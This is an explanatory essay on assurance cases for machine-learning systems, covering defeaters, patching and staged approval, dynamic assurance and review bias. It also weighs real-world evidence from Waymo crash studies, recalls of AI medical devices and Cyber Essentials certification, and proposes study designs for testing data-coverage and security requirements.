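According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a team can respond to a defeater by defeating it in turn, mitigating it, or accepting it as a residual risk. Relabelling could defeat this one, and a separate radar brake could mitigate it. Accepting it would require someone to sign a statement that the carmaker trusts the contractor, and having to sign may prompt a closer look.

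### When the system changes

Each piece of evidence is about a particular version of the system, so a change can invalidate it.

Widening the ODD to include fog raises the number of combinations from 8 to 12. If the dataset has no foggy images, coverage drops from 100% to 67%. Retraining on new images reopens claims A, B and C.

A security patch can change a model's results even if the model itself is unchanged. Paterson and colleagues describe a car whose hardware needs a lighter software library than the one used in development. The lighter library stores the model's numbers less precisely, which may make the detector perform worse, so the team has to repeat its verification on the car's hardware. Similarly, a patch to the library that decodes camera images could shift pixel values slightly and change the model's output in borderline cases.

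Hawkins and colleagues therefore require the deployment stage for every update, which conflicts with fast patching. Suppose attackers learn of a flaw in the decoding library. The supplier has a patch after two days, but repeating the safety tests takes six weeks. The carmaker must either install the patch at once, and run software in its cars that nobody has shown to be safe, or wait for the tests while attackers can use a known flaw.

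Whether to release a patch quickly or test it first depends on how exposed the flaw is and what the patch changes. There is strong reason to hurry if attackers can reach the flaw over the internet, and to test first if the patch changes the software that controls the brakes.

Companies that rent a model have even less control. Lee and colleagues note that the model's owner may update it without notice, so the company cannot freeze the version it assured.

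### Staged approval

Approval in stages can shorten the dangerous period without skipping the tests. For the decoding library, the carmaker might proceed like this:

1. Within two days, it switches off the connection through which attackers can reach the library, even if drivers lose a convenience feature.
2. It runs 100,000 recorded frames through the old and new software and compares the outputs.
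3. It runs the new version in parallel on ordinary trips while the old one still controls the car. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment.
4. It releases the patch to a few cars, then to the rest.

If all the outputs in the second step are identical, most of the earlier test results still apply. If the frames were independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the outputs differ in no more than about three frames in 100,000. But a single camera at ten frames per second records 100,000 frames in under three hours, so the recordings should come from many trips and conditions.

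A regulator could approve this procedure in advance, much as the FDA does with change control plans. The comparison is less useful for a retrained model, because its outputs are supposed to change. After retraining, the team would have to repeat the data, training and verification stages.

### Dynamic assurance cases

A dynamic assurance case links its claims to measurements that continue after release. If a measurement crosses a limit, the linked claim is no longer established, and the system may have to switch to a fallback.

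Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose such a link for the object detector in their valet-parking system. They build a Bayesian network, a model of how conditions affect one another's probabilities, to combine data quality, the detection model's robustness and the surroundings. While the car drives, the network takes in measured conditions such as light and rain, and estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) similarly proposes to keep re-estimating the main quantities in its reliability model.

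These estimates change only when the inputs that engineers have connected to them change. If the contractor swapped labels, the car's light and rain sensors would give the same readings, so a score based on them would not change.

People can notice what the sensors do not measure. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis that is in clinical use and in trials. Its use revealed a hazard the designers had not listed, in which the system detects cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

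Updating an assurance case with new evidence does not make it safe for the model to keep learning by itself. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that the case for such a model would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this usually infeasible.

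### Bias, confidence and paperwork

People who write an assurance case usually want it accepted, so they may look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, and preparing the case had become a paperwork exercise.

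Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed *Assurance 2.0* (2020) because they had seen assurance cases flounder when applied to machine learning and security. Their method requires a systematic search for defeaters and a record of each one with the answer to it. It also asks for deductive arguments where possible, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. A deductive argument would have helped with the pedestrian detector, because having images of every combination does not guarantee that the detector will learn the right behaviour from them. Anyone trying to close that gap would soon have to add a claim about labels.

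*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a further remedy, the counter-case, which is an argument for the opposite conclusion. A reviewer whose job is to argue that the detector is unsafe has a good reason to ask who labelled the images. But no one can show that a list of defeaters is complete, just as no one can for a list of operating conditions, so it seems wise to have an outsider with a different background argue the counter-case.

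Another criticism is that a case rarely shows how much confidence it deserves. Multiplying the probabilities of its claims is reliable only if the claims are independent. If a case depends on 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 36%. Without assuming independence, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It would be near 95% if all the doubts came from one contractor, because the claims would then tend to be all true or all false.

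Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can express confidence in an assurance case. That seems right, but it leaves regulators without a clear threshold for approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that their method leaves practitioners to set thresholds for their own system and its risks. Two assessors could therefore read the same case and reach different decisions.

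AMLAS can also become a paperwork exercise. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, and a team could complete them all without anyone challenging them. Publishing the case, as happened with SMIRK, at least lets outsiders look for mistakes. A regulator could also ask what the search for defeaters has changed. If it never led to a new test, a tighter limit or a redesign, it was probably not very thorough.

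It is still unclear how much AMLAS improves safety. Paterson and colleagues cite the published applications as evidence that teams can use it, and they are still studying how effective it is. Their open questions are how to set precise metrics, justify the data requirements in terms of safety, and keep the evidence valid over a system's life.

### Relying less on the learned component

Another response is to make the safety case depend less on the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and others, describes a monitor in which only a sensor uses machine learning. The guards, which decide when the vehicle is about to leave its permitted limits, need more assurance than the sensor, and guards that used machine learning might be impossible to verify. Adelard likewise recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component.

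A guard can greatly reduce what the case has to prove about the model. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate brake catches 99% of those misses, both systems miss only about one pedestrian in 100,000. The benefit shrinks if both fail in the same situations. If half of the detector's misses involve people who step out from behind a parked van too late for either system, both miss about one in 2,000.

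At the gas plant, a fixed concentration limit can serve as the guard, while the limits on a street depend on where people are. In the design with a learned sensor, engineers can verify the guard's logic completely, but the guard will not brake if the sensor wrongly classifies the road as empty.

A radar brake with fixed rules avoids this problem because it does not learn from the contractor's labels. Engineers would still have to show that the radar can pick out a pedestrian on a rainy night.

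## Evidence from systems in use

An assurance case predicts how a system will perform, and records from use can test the prediction. To learn whether the methods themselves prevent failures, researchers have to compare systems built with them and similar systems built without them. They can do this in several ways, listed from the strongest to the weakest:

- A controlled comparison follows two groups over the same period. If a lottery decides which system goes into which group, the groups should differ only by chance.
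- A before-and-after study follows one group through a change. It can't separate that change from anything else that happened at the time.
- Recall and incident counts record known failures, usually without the number of uses.
- Expert opinion records what people believe about failures.

Even a well-designed study may not test the effect of data coverage. The best evidence on driverless cars compares them with a large group of human drivers, not with cars trained on data with worse coverage.

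### Driverless cars and human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), comes from Waymo itself. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and uses police records of human crashes as the benchmark. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, on a page that the company updates. The table gives its counts of crashes with any reported injury. The intervals follow from the counts if one treats the human rate as exact.

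| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The published figures imply that Waymo vehicles were in three crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. That is a 95% reduction, with an interval of roughly 85% to 99%.

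The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made a more independent comparison. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

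Results for single crash types are less certain because the counts are small. Waymo's cars hit another car from behind twice, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, a ratio of 0.60, but the interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. That range is consistent with anything from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many.

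IIHS still depends on Waymo for the mileage and written crash descriptions. Companies must report incidents far smaller than those people report to the police, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 83% higher than the human rate.

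The researchers' judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result, though. Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers only if about 139 of the 308 rejected incidents, or 45%, belonged in the count. Police were involved in some way in 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected across all the companies. Adding 16% of Waymo's rejected incidents would still leave its rate about 44% lower than that of human drivers.

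The choice of human benchmark has a large effect too. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Removing the first correction makes the two benchmarks easier to compare (all figures are injury crashes per million miles):

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS benchmark |
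|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The benchmarks agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. Most of that gap probably arises because Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense areas where its cars mainly drive, while IIHS counted the whole urban region. Weighting seems fairer, since all drivers crash more on dense streets. With the IIHS benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's crash reduction in San Francisco would shrink from 90% to about 64%.

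Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Three kinds of record therefore show the same pattern, and reporting differences could not easily explain all three.

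### What crash rates can show about coverage

A crash rate measures the whole service. Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor and support from remote staff, and automated driving removes the risk of a drunk or tired driver. During the IIHS study, the driverless cars also stayed off freeways. Good data coverage may have contributed to the low crash rate, but none of these studies measured its effect.

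They also can't show which conditions the cars handle poorly, because Waymo does not publish its mileage by weather or light. In the IIHS data, 26 of the 64 crashes happened in the dark. If the cars drove half their miles in the dark, their crash rate was lower there than in daylight (1.0 against 1.5 per million miles), but if they drove only a quarter of their miles in the dark, it was about twice as high (2.1 against 1.0).

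The crash rate leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, even if they happen repeatedly.

Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Like a test set, a crash record is evidence only about the conditions it covers.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

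Medical devices allow a more relevant comparison, because some makers report testing their product on patients or patient data and others don't. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database. Sixty (6.3%) had at least one recall. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

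The type of company had a larger effect. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch early could explain this, but large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

A follow-up study weakens the link with validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices from the same FDA list, so it is not an independent replication. The raw figures look much like the earlier result:

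| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After adjustment, most of the difference disappeared. For a typical radiology device with no other warning signs, the model's estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The 95% intervals, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, largely overlap. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the interval for that ratio (0.84 to 3.52) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

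Hardware is part of the explanation. Products that combine software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, because they have more parts that can fail.

But the adjustment may also have removed some of the real effect, because the model controlled for problems that users had reported, such as wrong outputs. If poor validation leads to wrong outputs, and wrong outputs lead to a recall, then comparing only devices with the same reported problems hides part of validation's effect. The true effect could lie between the raw and adjusted figures.

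Even a clear link between validation and recalls would not show that data coverage is linked to failures, because a device counts as validated even if its maker tested it only at a single hospital that treats no children. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues found that 13 of 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only one of those 13 studies gave results by sex, and two by age.

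Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of their 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind that a gap in the data might cause, while others involved physical hazards or delays. They could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A model that misses disease in a small group of patients may never be recalled, because nobody has noticed the problem.

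### Certification and security incidents

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provides some of the most direct evidence on whether basic security controls work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it covers five areas of technical control, including firewalls, software updates and access control. Organisations can assess themselves and have their answers checked, or pay for outsiders to test their systems.

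The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing organisations with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

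In both cases, organisations chose whether to get certified. By early 2024 just over 31,000 had done so, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to the news site The Record. A company that seeks a certificate probably already has someone who cares about security, so it might have had fewer incidents even without the scheme (a selection effect).

Selection alone could explain the 80% figure only if certified organisations would have claimed one-fifth as often as the others even without the controls, and the 92% figure only if they would have claimed about one-twelfth as often. Such a strong selection effect is unlikely, so the controls probably prevent some incidents. It is unclear how many, partly because a company that received free insurance with its certificate may forget about the insurance and never claim.

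The wealth manager St James's Place required certification across its network of partner firms, and the NCSC reports about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. This before-and-after comparison avoids comparing different organisations. But companies often introduce such a rule after a bad year, after which incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Without a similar network that did not change its rules, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from certification.

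The government's own 2024 impact evaluation relies partly on surveys. For example, 80% of respondents, most of whom had paid for a certificate, agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack.

Opinion is less favourable among some people who work with AI. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten said they had to trust blindly that other companies were compliant, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited through their own networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, so the numbers are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but the interviews do suggest problems that a study of certificates should check for.

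### From office networks to learned models

The Cyber Essentials results should carry over best to conventional intrusion, such as ransomware on the computer that runs a hospital's X-ray model. Even there, the benefit may be smaller than in an office, because the hospital can't always update an old scanner.

The results provide almost no evidence about attacks on the model itself. None of the five controls stops someone from putting a sticker on a road sign or swapping labels in a dataset. The comparison also would not have counted such attacks even if they had happened, because the claims an office insurer receives are for ransomware and fraud.

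The insurance figures also do not cover products such as cars and medical devices. Under UN R155, the United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, regulators approve a vehicle type only if the carmaker manages security risks throughout the vehicle's life. The effects of this regulation and of the American rules on medical device security have to be measured on the products themselves.

### Why the evidence is thin

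Serious failures are rare. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time:

$$e^{-50/45} \approx 0.33$$

The fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal-crash rate is below that of human drivers. Recorded harm from attacks is even rarer. The FDA knows of no injury from the device-security incidents it lists, so a study that counted injuries could not show a reduction.

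Human drivers and driverless-car companies also report crashes differently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Until 2025, however, a driverless car that scraped its underside on a parking-lot entrance counted as a crash. In June 2025 the American road safety regulator raised the reporting threshold for property damage, so the number of reports could fall without any change in safety.

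Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on the same federal reports, describes further traps:

- Towing is a poor sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did, probably because companies collect any car that can't resume driving by itself.
- About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. In the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless cases involved an injury, against 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.
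- Companies write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated car was the one that struck the other vehicle. A language model that read only the descriptions agreed in just seven. Human readers could be misled in the same way.

Most records also lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but American law does not require this, and other companies release little or none. Recall databases do not include the number of patients each device examined. A device used on a million scans has more chances to fail than one used on a thousand, and its faults are also more likely to be discovered. For security, the denominator would be the number of attempted attacks, which nobody knows.

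Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such problems arise because regulators collect the data to spot defects, but others use them to compare products. They also describe a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid, because the operator has the best data on mileage and failures but also has a stake in the result.

Direct tests on patients would help, but they are scarce, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports. The AI Act's data and security requirements do not apply yet, so no product has had to meet them.

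### A study of a coverage requirement

A hospital group could test the effect of data coverage without putting patients at risk. Developers would train two versions of an X-ray model with the same design, settings and number of images. They would train one on the data as collected. For the other, they would replace some common images with examples of combinations missing from that data, such as children scanned on portable machines. Both versions would then analyze every new X-ray in the background while radiologists treated patients as usual. Specialists who did not know which version had produced which answer would later establish the correct diagnosis.

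Because both versions see the same patients, differences between hospitals cancel out. The study would still have to be large. Suppose that, among children with the disease, the better-covered version catches 12% whom the other misses, and misses 4% whom the other catches. About 194 such children would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of X-rays show children on portable machines and a tenth of those have the disease, the hospitals need

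$$\frac{194}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 97{,}000 \text{ X-rays}$$

The overall error rate would barely move, so the researchers would have to name the conditions of interest before they saw any results.

This would isolate the effect of better data. A legal requirement might have a smaller effect, because companies could meet it by leaving awkward combinations off their list. To test the requirement itself, a regulator could recruit manufacturers and decide by lottery which of them must comply a year early, while all of them report failures and uses in the same way. If $Y$ is the number of failures per 10,000 uses, the estimated effect is

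$$\bigl(Y_{\text{early, after}} - Y_{\text{early, before}}\bigr) - \bigl(Y_{\text{late, after}} - Y_{\text{late, before}}\bigr)$$

If failures per 10,000 uses fell from 8 to 5 in the early group and from 8 to 7 in the late group, the requirement would have prevented about 2 failures per 10,000 uses, not 3. The regulator would have to count every manufacturer in its assigned group, because excluding those that complied badly would bring back the selection effect.

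### A study of a security standard

Real attacks are too rare for a study to measure a standard's effect by counting them. If one plant in 1,000 suffers a serious attack on its AI each year and a standard halves that rate, a study would need about 47,000 plants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction within a year.

Researchers could test whether an AI security standard works by hiring a team to attack systems with and without it. If 200 plants applied for free help with the standard, a lottery could give it to 100 of them now and to the rest a year later. Because all 200 would have applied, the comparison would not be skewed by differences between plants that wanted help and plants that didn't. Before the second group received help, an independent team would attack a safe copy of each plant's system, with the same time and budget and without knowing which plants had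 been helped. If the standard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 60% to 40%, about 95 plants in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

The study should include some attacks that appeared after the standard was published. Otherwise it would mostly measure how well plants had prepared for a known list of attacks.

UN R155 allows a cheaper comparison, though without random assignment. In the EU, it applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024, so for two years dealers sold cars approved under the old rules alongside cars approved under the new ones. A team could buy both kinds and try the same attacks on each. The two kinds also differ in age, electronics and number of internet connections, so the team would need several pairs of similar models from the same makers.

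Hired attackers measure how easily a system can be compromised, but not how often criminals will attack it or how much harm they will do. A standard that protects well against an attack nobody attempts would score highly in these tests without preventing any harm, so the team should choose its attacks from the threat models of the plants and carmakers it tests.
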